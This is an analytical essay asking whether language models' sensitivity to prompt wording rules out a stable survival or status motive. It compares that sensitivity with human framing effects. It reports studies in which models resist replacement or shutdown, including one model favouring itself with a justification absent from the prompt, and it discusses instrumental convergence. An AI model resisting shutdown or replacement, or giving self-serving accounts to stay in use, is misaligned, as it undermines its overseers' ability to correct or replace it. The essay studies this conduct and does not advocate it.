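# Whether framing sensitivity rules out stable motives in language models, given human framing effects

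## The argument from framing sensitivity and the terms it uses

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies increasingly rely on them to make decisions and carry out tasks. Some of those decisions concern the model itself, such as whether a firm should replace it or whether it should allow a shutdown. In experiments on such decisions, models often resist being replaced or shut down, and how often they do so depends heavily on how the experimenter words the prompt. Sceptics take this as a sign that the resistance doesn't come from a real motive to survive. The usual reply is that wording sways people too, and nobody concludes from this that people don't care about staying alive.

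Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the behaviour in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an openly downloadable model from OpenAI, the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use at a company and one that might replace it. The newer system led on all three tests, by roughly nine, five and one points. When the prompt described the model as the system in use, the model acknowledged that the newer system scored higher but answered "retain", citing its own integration with the company's safety and audit systems, which the prompt did not mention. Given the same scores, it answered "update" when the prompt described it as the newer system or as an outside evaluator.

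The example is fairly typical. Across 1,000 scenarios, gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in both roles about 55 percent of the time, and most of the 23 models studied did so more than 40 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 percent of scenarios.

Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, after which it can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, they train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers so that it speaks as one fairly steady character, usually a helpful assistant. This character is the model's persona, and a prompt can alter it. According to Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Anthropic treats Claude as a persona running on a network that can also produce other characters. The prompt is all the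 text the model receives before it answers, and it often begins with a system prompt, in which whoever operates the model sets out its role and rules. The network gives each possible next piece of text a probability and the software draws one, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it picks less likely ones. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so experimenters repeat it; Hao and Ho drew 64 answers per scenario from each model. A model that chose at random between two options in each role would favour itself in both roles 25 percent of the time, so of the figures above, 28 percent is barely higher than chance, while 55 percent is well above it.

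### The sceptical argument

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent with a stable motive acts on it in the same way under every equivalent reframing, meaning every change of wording that leaves the options, the outcomes and their probabilities the same.
2. Language models do not act in the same way under every equivalent reframing when their own survival is at issue.
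3. So language models have no stable motive to survive.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the same holds if the argument is about status instead. Premise 1 is the invariance premise. Models answer partly at random, so "in the same way" has to mean "with the same probability". If *f* and *g* are two equivalent wordings of a choice about shutdown, the premise requires that P(resist | *f*) = P(resist | *g*).

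Sceptics seldom state the argument this bluntly, but its parts have been published. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) come close to the invariance premise in *Beyond Mimicry*, where they look for coherent patterns that persist across varied framings to distinguish preference from mimicry. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) is closer to the conclusion. In its tests, extended prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while more constrained prompts suppressed it in most. The paper attributes the appearance of self-preservation entirely to the statistical weight of human talk about survival.

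### Frames, stakes and circumstances

A *motive* is a lasting internal state that makes an agent tend to bring about or keep some outcome when the agent believes that outcome is at stake. For example, a thrifty shopper is thrifty even on a day when she buys nothing, and her thrift shows when she could lose money. The *stakes* of a choice are what the agent would gain or lose, with respect to a given motive, by choosing one option over another. If a shop charges £97 in cash and £100 by card, the stakes for her thrift are £3.

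A *frame* is a way of wording or presenting a choice. For example, a shop that charges less for cash than for cards can put up a sign for a cash discount or a card surcharge. Switching signs is an *equivalent reframing*, because the customer faces the same two prices either way. If the switch changes how the customer pays, that change is a *framing effect*.

A *change of circumstance*, by contrast, alters the stakes, the agent's beliefs about them, or the competing reasons. For example, the shop might widen the gap to £30. She might hear, rightly or wrongly, that her bank refunds card charges, or she might be late for a train and find the card quicker. Her behaviour may change in each case, but nobody would think her less thrifty for it.

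By these definitions, the opening example is not a framing effect. A prompt that casts the model as the system in use also gives it something to lose, so an agent with a survival motive should answer differently there. Migliarini and colleagues count the reversal as evidence for a bias towards self-preservation, and a sceptic is mistaken to cite it as evidence of instability. The reversal does not establish a motive either, because a model told to speak as the incumbent may only be playing that role. Migliarini and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure captures revealed preferences, not underlying motivations.

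Much of the other evidence has the same problem. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) re-examined an experiment in which models had interfered with their own shutdown. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority over the task. They suggest that ambiguous instructions had caused it, though they do not rule out self-preservation. Their clarification changes the model's circumstances, since it gives the model a stronger competing reason to comply. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* highlights another example from work by Palisade Research, a safety organisation. The sentence "You will never run again" seemed to set off resistance, though models still resisted when the prompt made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. The sentence makes the shutdown permanent, which raises the stakes,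 but the researchers' own guess is that such dramatic wording leads models to infer that the situation is fictional, which would alter their beliefs. On either reading, the sentence changes the options or outcomes as the model understands them.

It can even be hard to say what a model has at stake. Hao and Ho trained models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, none of which expressed preferences or value judgments. Models trained to identify with their weights, the numbers that training fixes inside the network, were 45 percentage points more likely than the untrained versions to reject a plan to delete those weights. But when an identical copy would carry on elsewhere, they approved their own shutdown and deletion in 74 percent of answers. Two prompts that look like rewordings of "we will replace you" may therefore differ in whether the model would say that any part of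 it ends.

Evidence for premise 2, then, would have to come from changing the wording and nothing else. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) comes fairly close. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), thirteen models worked through maths problems, learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down, and counted as resisting if they managed to answer later problems anyway. They resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Moving an instruction might change its authority, but then one would expect the models to obey the system prompt more.

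*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the cleanest test. Each of 82 models was asked 20 times per wording to vote for A or B as if it were a living person. Anyone who votes A survives, and anyone who votes B dies unless enough others also vote B. When the wording opened with the individual's safety under A, the models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials. When it described the rule through what happens to the group, they chose B in 68.8 percent. The outcomes are the same under both wordings except in an exact tie, for which the group wording doesn't specify a result. Because the life at stake is an imagined human's, the finding bears on premise 2 only indirectly.

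There is also some evidence that rewording matters less than the headline cases suggest. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of models' choices between countries, reports significant shifts in 10 percent of its comparisons for paraphrases and in 37 percent for changes in the setting where a model was supposedly at work. Premise 2 is still probably true, and the invariance premise is the weaker of the two. Premise 2 requires only one equivalent rewording that shifts the probability of resistance, and it would be odd if choices about shutdown were the only kind that wording didn't affect.

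### The human comparison

People routinely violate the invariance premise. In the Asian disease problem, the standard demonstration, most people prefer to save some lives for certain when the options are described in terms of lives saved, but prefer a gamble when the same options are described in terms of deaths. The same can happen when a person's own life is at risk. A patient might agree to an operation on hearing that ninety in a hundred survive it, but refuse on hearing that ten in a hundred die. The patient wants to live in both cases, which is why the figure matters to him.

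People have stable motives, yet their choices shift under equivalent reframing, so it is false that every agent with a stable motive chooses the same way however the options are framed. A sceptic could save that premise by denying that people have stable motives. But "stable motive" would then mean something very demanding, and people who lack one still look before they cross the road and take their medicine. An engineer who learned that a model had no stable motive in that sense would learn almost nothing about whether it will resist being switched off.

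The comparison with human framing effects removes one argument against a survival motive in models but gives no evidence for one. A program that scanned its prompt for the word "die" and rejected any option containing it would change its answers with the wording, as the patient does, yet it would have no wish to live. Framing sensitivity can therefore occur with or without a survival motive. We attribute that motive to people on other evidence, such as what they do in a fire, and finding the same sensitivity to wording in a model does not provide that evidence for the model.

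### What else can look like a motive

Some of the disagreement comes from treating other things, such as stated preferences, as motives. A stated preference is what an agent reports wanting, which can differ from what it does. The shopper, for example, may insist that money doesn't matter to her. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares language models' stated preferences with their behavior on matters such as risk, fairness and reciprocity. Models could understate or overstate a motive to survive. Migliarini and colleagues worry that post-training teaches models to deny any motive of self-preservation, which would make a denial poor evidence that they lack one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 advocated for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios, but a plea made within a fiction is also poor evidence that a model has such a motive.

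A single choice is even weaker evidence of a stable motive, because it depends partly on chance, and a run of identical choices in one narrow set-up adds little. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in artificial shutdown scenarios, and states that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention.

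Habit is harder to separate from motive because both last. A habit is a tendency to respond to a cue regardless of the consequences. A shopper who habitually cuts out coupons for products she stopped buying years ago would keep doing so even if the coupons became worthless. The counterpart in a model would be a learned script that the mere mention of shutdown triggers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that existing studies cannot yet distinguish the two, so what looks like self-preservation in pursuit of a goal could be a simpler pattern triggered by the scenario's design.

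That worry is strongest for survival and status, because human writing is full of both. People plead for their lives in novels, court records and news reports, and they write about promotions, snubs, rivals and reputations at least as often. A network trained to continue such text will learn how someone facing death or demotion tends to talk and act, whether or not it acquires any motive of its own. Fortune (2026) reports a similar suggestion from University of California researchers, who found models acting to preserve other models and thought they could be reproducing patterns from human data. Even if a tendency came from human writing, however, it could still be a lasting internal state. Survival also raises a concern known as instrumental convergence, which is that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off.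 Experimenters seem to have studied status much less, so most of the evidence concerns survival.

The sceptic still has a point without the invariance premise, because some kinds of variation with context surely do count against a motive. If a model's resistance to shutdown depended on punctuation and never on what the model stood to lose, it would be unreasonable to call that resistance a wish to survive. The argument therefore needs a weaker premise than the demand for sameness under every equivalent reframing, and which one to use remains an open question. The new premise must allow that the patient and the shopper have motives, while still setting a condition that a model could fail to meet.

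## How framing changes human choices, and by how much

Evidence that people fail the invariance premise comes from decades of psychological experiments, most modelled on one questionnaire. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Most of the students (72 percent) chose A.

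A second group of 155 students read the same story with the programmes described differently. Under Programme C, "400 people will die". Programme D carried a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, yet C is the same as A (if 400 of the 600 die, 200 survive), and D is the same as B. The respondents were students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

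Neither majority made a mistake on its own, because all four programmes save 200 people on average and someone can reasonably prefer either the certain rescue or the gamble. But together the two majorities violate description invariance, the rule that a preference between two options should not depend on how they are described. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* calls this one of the least controversial principles of rational choice. The rule concerns the rationality of preferences, whereas the invariance premise concerns motives.

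### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which divides a choice into two phases. A person first settles on a way of seeing the options, including a reference point, which is the outcome she treats as neutral. She then evaluates each option by how far its outcomes lie above or below that point. If an option yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q*, its overall value is

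V = π(*p*)·v(*x*) + π(*q*)·v(*y*)

where v gives the subjective value of a gain or loss and π turns a probability into a decision weight.

The value curve flattens in both directions from the reference point, so saving the first 200 people adds more value than saving the next 200, and the first 200 deaths subtract more than the next 200. Describing outcomes as people saved makes 600 deaths the reference point, so each survivor counts as a gain. Describing them as people dying makes zero deaths the reference point, so each death counts as a loss.

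Tversky and Kahneman later estimated the curve from people's choices, and Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives their median result as v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains and v(*x*) = −2.25(−*x*)^0.88 for losses. If we leave the probabilities unweighted for simplicity, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain rescue has the higher value. In the other wording, 400 certain deaths come to about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about −418, so the gamble has the higher value. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. It multiplies both options in the second wording, so it doesn't change which has the higher value, and the flattening of the curve alone produces the reversal.

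Loss aversion matters more when a shop charges one price for cash and a higher price for credit cards. Tversky and Kahneman report that credit-card industry representatives wanted shops to call the difference a cash discount, not a card surcharge. A surcharge is a loss relative to the lower price, while a forgone discount is only a missed gain.

On this account, a person's values stay the same when the wording changes. She values each additional survivor whichever reference point she adopts, and at equal odds she would always choose more survivors over fewer. The wording changes her reference point, which changes how willing she is to take risks. The leading explanation of human framing effects therefore assumes that people have a stable concern for lives even when their choices shift.

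That helps the human comparison only as far as prospect theory is right, and the theory is probably incomplete. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (DeKay and colleagues, 2022) reports three "metastudies", each made up of many tiny experiments with different combinations of features. Among their 2,338 participants, the framing effect was up to twice as large when a slightly risky option replaced the certain one, whereas prospect theory predicts the opposite. The theory also does little to explain framing effects in choices that involve no risk.

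### Types of framing and their sizes

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) proposed the usual classification of framing effects, which Kühberger follows. The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*, in which the wording presents a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses. In *attribute framing*, the wording describes a single feature positively or negatively, as when a butcher calls ground beef 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat. In *goal framing*, a message stresses the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it. For example, a leaflet might describe what readers gain by using sunscreen or what they risk by going without it.

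Psychologists often report the size of such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. For framing effects in general, Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled over 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found *d* = 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018, correcting for journals' tendency to publish only significant results, and found a larger effect of 0.52, even though such corrections usually shrink an effect. The Many Labs project, which counted every participating laboratory's result whatever the outcome, found 0.60 for risky-choice framing. By Kühberger's conversion, an effect of 0.60 is like raising the share of people who choose an option from 36 to 64 percent.

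The percentages are easier to compare. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports answers to the disease problem from 42 countries, and *Online panels in social science research* reports replications on two commercial survey platforms, MTurk and Prime Panels. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave American adults four scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

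| Source | Chose the certain option, gain wording | Chose the certain option, loss wording | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of 1999, as reported by Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* | 66.2% | 36.5% | 30 |
| *Online panels in social science research*, MTurk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 33 |
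| *Online panels in social science research*, Prime Panels | 63.7% | 37.1% | 27 |
| DeKay, standard wording | 76.2% | 52.5% | 24 |

The effect is real, but the famous 50-point shift is roughly twice what later researchers usually find. In DeKay's sample, slightly more than half still chose the certain option under the loss wording, so the majority preference didn't reverse. The size of the effect also varies by country. In the COVIDiSTRESS survey, the share choosing the certain option fell under the loss wording from 53.8 to 35.3 percent in the Czech Republic and from 68.4 to 27.1 percent in Australia. Familiarity with the problem seems to offer little protection, because people on the survey platforms who had seen it before showed an effect of about the same size.

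There is less evidence on the other types of framing. Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis on describing things in positive or negative terms, and it covered 25 studies about food. The wording had a strong effect on people's attitudes (*d* = 0.82) and almost none on their intentions (*d* = 0.05). Goal framing has a very small effect on persuasion, about 0.10. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found a moderate framing effect of 0.50 when different people read each wording, along with some evidence of publication bias.

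### When the same person sees both wordings

Most of these figures compare two groups of people, so they don't directly show that anybody would contradict themselves. Tversky and Kahneman did give the same people two equivalent problems. In the first, a game has a 75 percent chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game begins, the player must choose whether the second stage would give her a certain $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. The second problem offers a direct choice between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. The prizes and overall odds are the same in both problems, because 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent.

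Of the 205 people who answered both problems, 101 made matching choices. Another 83 chose the $30 in the staged game and the $45 in the direct choice, while 21 did the reverse. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people evaluate the staged game as if they had already reached the second stage, which makes the $30 look certain when it isn't.

Framing effects tend to be smaller when the same person sees both versions of a question. Researchers have long worried that people who notice the connection will repeat their first answer, so they usually mask it by separating the versions with other questions or a delay. But Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, detected both attribute and risky-choice framing effects without masking, and found no convincing evidence that masking helped.

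Framing may affect some people less than others. Lawson (2021) reports that reflective and numerate people chose more consistently, even when they saw the two versions on different days. However, this result comes from a conference poster, and Kühberger's review finds only small effects of numeracy and no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people generally want their preferences not to depend on wording, but often don't know how to resolve an inconsistency once they notice it. That makes sense in the disease problem, where neither choice is obviously the one to give up. Aczel and colleagues suggest that people may not regard the two versions as the same problem in the first place.

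### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

Sher and McKenzie, whose work Kühberger summarises, point out that speakers tend to describe something by whichever property is higher than expected. Calling a cup half full suggests that the speaker expected it to be emptier, and saying that a programme will save 200 people hints that 200 is a good result. This account is called information leakage because listeners can learn something from the speaker's choice of words.

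Leakage matters for the argument about motives because a change in what the listener believes is a change of circumstance. If leakage explained the whole human effect, the disease problem would not be a counterexample to the invariance premise, but it probably doesn't explain everything. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an equal chance of two or six. The birds showed a framing effect comparable to the human one, with no speaker's words to interpret. Because the training changed the birds' experience and not a description, the result supports the idea of a reference point more directly than it supports any claim about language.

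Mandel's objection, as DeKay explains it, is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, since some of the others might survive too. Likewise, they may take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option then looks better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so a perfectly consistent person would switch from the certain option to the gamble. Mandel found that such readings were common when the certain option mentioned only the survivors or only the deaths.

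One way to reduce the framing effect is to describe both options completely, so that the certain option includes both the 200 who live and the 400 who die. In earlier studies, most of them small, this typically made the effect disappear. DeKay tested complete descriptions again with 1,697 participants. Under the standard wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8 percent of the time in the gain version and 47.5 percent in the loss version. With complete descriptions, they chose it 25.0 and 34.9 percent of the time. The gap shrank from about 24 points to 10, so incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the usual effect, whether through Mandel's "at least" reading or because a one-sided description sounds good or bad.

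The choice of which outcomes to mention can also amplify, remove or reverse the framing effect, as DeKay and Dou showed in 2024 in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. In DeKay's later data, 11.3 percent of choices went to the gamble when the text gave only the good side of the certain option and only the bad side of the gamble, compared with 82.3 percent when it gave only the bad side of the certain option and only the good side of the gamble. A reader who filled in the missing numbers would see the same two options each time, but it would be unfair to call someone inconsistent for not assuming what the text left out.

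The remaining 10 points still count against the invariance premise, though leakage might explain some of them, since even the complete descriptions use "saved" in one version and "die" in the other. Leakage is a harder explanation to defend for the staged game. Its odds are stated in full and neither version is worded more positively, yet about half of the people who answered both versions chose differently between them.

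The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects on other grounds. He argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even when she knows they describe the same thing. His example, which Kühberger recounts, is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. The killing would be both obedience to Artemis and the murder of his child. Each description brings out a real reason, one for the killing and one against it.

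Kühberger replies that this defence is much less convincing when the descriptions differ only arithmetically. It is hard to see a reason to prefer a project with a 70 percent chance of success over one with a 30 percent chance of failure. He seems to be right about such cases, and the disease problem looks like one of them, since "200 saved" and "400 dead" don't involve separate duties. Agamemnon's case is still useful for thinking about motives, because he has two, piety and love for his daughter, and neither goes away when he attends to the other.

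### Which choices wording can change

Framing affects people's choices, but this doesn't show that wording can make them choose anything. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, many researchers once saw framing as one of many little things, even the decor of a room, that shifted people's judgments. The blog argues that this wider picture needs revisiting, although framing effects are very real.

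Wording may change close decisions and leave clear ones alone. In the disease problem, both programmes have the same expected number of survivors, so a wish to save as many people as possible doesn't favour either. Some other consideration has to settle the choice, and the wording can supply it. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people about a shopping decision that could easily go either way. When a shop twenty minutes away offered $5 off a $15 calculator, 68 percent said they would make the trip. When the calculator cost $125, only 29 percent said they would, although the total bill, the saving and the journey were the same.

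Prospect theory makes the guess more precise. With the value curve used above, again with unweighted probabilities, it predicts that people will prefer a certain rescue to the gamble if it saves more than about 172 people under the "saved" wording, or more than about 222 under the "die" wording. The wording should therefore change the choice only between those two numbers, and someone offered a certain rescue of 400 should accept it under either wording. People's value curves differ, so these thresholds would be less sharp across a population.

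The experimental evidence supports this only in part. In DeKay and colleagues' metastudies, some of the certain options and gambles had unequal expected values, or average results. Kühberger reports that the framing effect persisted across almost all the variations in those metastudies, averaging about 26 percentage points, so it evidently doesn't require a perfect tie.

Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, varied wording and value separately and had the same people make dozens of choices for real money. Participants negotiated over land. In each trial they chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcome described as land they would gain or lose. In the first of three studies, wording and value affected choices by similar amounts. Participants took the gamble in 41 percent of gain trials and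 58 percent of loss trials. They took it in 39 percent of trials when the safe option had the higher expected value and 60 percent when the gamble did.

The effect of value was weaker in loss trials, which implies that wording mattered more when the safe option had the higher expected value than when the gamble did. This is evidence against the idea that framing simply fades as the options move apart in value, but the differences in value were probably too small to settle the question. In one example trial, the safe option gave 4 hectares and the gamble averaged 4.8. Participants who planned to think carefully showed a smaller framing effect than those who planned to answer spontaneously, while the effect of value stayed about the same.

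*Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* describes an inverted-U pattern, in which framing has less influence when the gamble's probabilities are extreme, such as 1 or 99 percent, than when they are moderate. Larger sums don't seem to remove the effect. In an experiment with real payoffs that Kühberger and colleagues published in 2002, the usual effect appeared only with the larger amounts, because people took the gamble under either wording when little money was involved. *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging* reports a similar pattern in a money task, where the effect was weakest when participants started with $25 and strongest when they started with $50.

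The clearest evidence that framing can lead people to reject a plainly better option comes from another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which each person faced two decisions at once. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of 150 respondents, 73 percent chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

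The $10 advantage was small compared with the sums involved, so its size can't explain why nobody turned it down. People chose the better pair when they could see the advantage, but mostly missed it when they had to do the addition themselves. In a version with smaller sums, in which one participant in ten played for real money, 60 percent still picked the worse pair. These people presumably wanted the money as much as anyone else did, and showing them the same figures in a different layout would probably have been enough to make them choose the better pair.

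## Why survival and status are still counted as human motives

The disease problem and similar problems mostly concern money or strangers' lives. Wording can also change what people choose when their own lives are at risk. How much people care about status, meaning respect and deference from others, depends on the setting. Psychologists still attribute survival and status motives to nearly everyone. Their evidence is what people will pay, learn and attempt in order to stay alive or be respected, and people can do all of that while answering a reworded question inconsistently.

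### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky published the best-known experiment on wording and survival in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery could kill the patient immediately but gave a better chance of living for five years than radiation did. Some respondents read how many patients in 100 would be alive at each point, and others how many would be dead.

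| | Surgery, alive | Surgery, dead | Radiation, alive | Radiation, dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18 percent of the 247 people who read about survivors chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. *Puzzle*, a popular retelling on Statistics.com, reports that 84 percent of physicians chose surgery when given the survival figure and 50 percent when given the mortality figure.

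Tversky and Kahneman's numbers cover only about half of the original respondents, and the overall effect seems to have been smaller. Macchi and Zulato (2021) report in *Numbers do not add up!* that 75 percent of respondents overall chose surgery under the survival wording and 58 percent under the mortality wording. They also point out that this effect is the opposite of the one in the disease problem, since the positive wording made the riskier option more popular. McNeil and colleagues thought that the step from no deaths to ten feels bigger than the one from 100 survivors to 90.

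Macchi and Zulato think many people misread the numbers. In the mortality version, the 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 by the end of the fifth year include both. A reader who treats these as separate groups will add them up and get 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation. Radiation then looks safer in the long run, when it is more dangerous. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival version, because anyone alive after five years was obviously alive after one.

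The first study repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, who chose between surgery and radiation. Under the survival wording, 81.3 percent chose surgery, compared with 20.0 percent under the mortality wording. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect too. The second study listed deaths among surgery patients as 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The effect vanished, with 73.3 percent choosing surgery under the survival wording and 71.1 percent under the mortality wording. In the third study, 430 people saw only the mortality figures. About half of those who saw the original format said the numbers were wrong. Of the 117 people in that group who chose radiation, 53 said they did so because it had better long-term results.

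If Macchi and Zulato are right, many people chose radiation because they believed fewer patients would die. Someone with a perfectly steady wish to live would also have switched, as with Mandel's "at least" readings of the disease problem. The famous result would then be fairly good evidence that people were trying to survive, but only weak evidence that they fail the invariance premise when their own survival is at stake.

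Misreading probably doesn't explain the whole framing effect. Macchi and Zulato report that one earlier study still found an effect when it gave the deaths for each period separately, though another did not. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of such experiments, found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when outcomes were described in terms of survival. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in those that examined actual decisions.

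### Choices that patients made for themselves

People who only imagine having cancer lose nothing by choosing carelessly. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave 132 patients with incurable chest diseases real advance directives, legal forms on which patients record the care they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. One version of the form already had the option that put comfort first marked, another had the option that put extending life first marked, and a third had nothing marked. Patients could cross out a marked option and choose differently.

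Halpern and colleagues analysed the forms of 94 patients. Comfort was chosen as the goal by 77 percent of patients whose form had it marked by default, 61 percent of those whose form had nothing marked and 43 percent of those whose form had life extension marked. The default also affected choices about particular treatments, with 54 percent of patients in the comfort group declining a feeding tube, compared with 26 percent in the life-extension group. When the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled and treated each missing form as a choice against comfort, the shares choosing comfort were closer together, at 50, 47 and 31 percent.

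Patients were less likely to take the marked box as medical advice, which would have made the default a change in their beliefs, because the nurse told them that chance would decide which form they received. After the forms came back, a researcher telephoned the patients, explained the defaults and offered to change their answers. Only two of the 95 who had returned forms wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. The study is small, but it is better evidence than the lung cancer experiment that people violate the invariance premise when their own lives are at stake.

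Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients may lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care, because the patients were sensitive to how the options were presented. The sceptic reasons similarly about models. The inference is reasonable here, but it concerns a narrow preference. The patients seem to have lacked a settled view of how much comfort they would give up for more time. Someone can lack such a view because she doesn't care about either, or because she cares a great deal about both and has never had to choose between them. The second explanation fits these patients much better.

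The choices people mark on a form may also be a poor guide to what happens later. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) describes a larger trial with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics. Defaults again changed the choices patients recorded, but the full report of the trial showed no change in clinical outcomes.

### Status and the goods that confer it

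Status depends on comparison, so researchers often study it by asking people whether they would rather have more of something or more than others have. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health such questions. In one, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half preferred the lower income that put them ahead of others.

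How much people cared about relative standing depended heavily on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that it mattered most for things such as attractiveness and intelligence and least for vacation time. In a later survey, published in 2005, they found that people cared least about being ahead in areas such as health and safety. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) repeated the exercise in France, with mostly consistent results.

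This variation isn't a framing effect, because the stakes for status differ. Having a longer holiday than one's colleagues brings little admiration, while being the cleverest person in the room may bring a lot, so someone who wanted status would care more about her rank in intelligence than in holidays. In the 2005 survey, people also cared more about relative standing for good things than for bad ones. This comes closer to framing, since the same improvement can be described as smoother roads or fewer potholes. But the survey used different items for the good and bad things, so it doesn't show that redescribing a single item would change anyone's answer.

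These surveys are also fairly weak evidence of a status motive. The questions are hypothetical, and choosing the smaller income means choosing for everyone else to be poorer, which some people who want status may think is wrong. Others may choose it for reasons unrelated to respect, such as suspecting that richer neighbours would outbid them for houses, whatever prices the survey tells them to assume.

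*The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) uses professional athletes' results as behavioural evidence. When a player earned less than the average and the gap widened, his performance got worse, and the effect was stronger in high-performing teams. This suggests that relative pay matters to players, but it could reflect resentment at unfair treatment as much as a desire for status. A club might also pay a player less because it can see that he is declining.

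### Criteria for a fundamental motive

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, give a more systematic account of what it takes to attribute a motive. They argued that people have a fundamental need for close relationships, and they began by listing what a fundamental motive should do. It should:

1. produce its effects readily in all but adverse conditions
2. affect people's emotions
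3. direct what people notice and think about
4. cause harm, for example to health, when people cannot satisfy it
5. prompt goal-directed behaviour, which eases off when people have had enough and can turn to a substitute
6. apply to all people
7. not derive from some other motive
8. affect many kinds of behaviour
9. have implications that go beyond a person's immediate psychological functioning.

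A person can meet all nine criteria and still choose differently when someone rewords the options. The fifth criterion even predicts much apparent inconsistency. Someone who has just drunk a litre of water will refuse a glass that she would have paid for an hour earlier, and thirst explains both responses. Loneliness is similar, since a person with many close friends has less reason to look for another.

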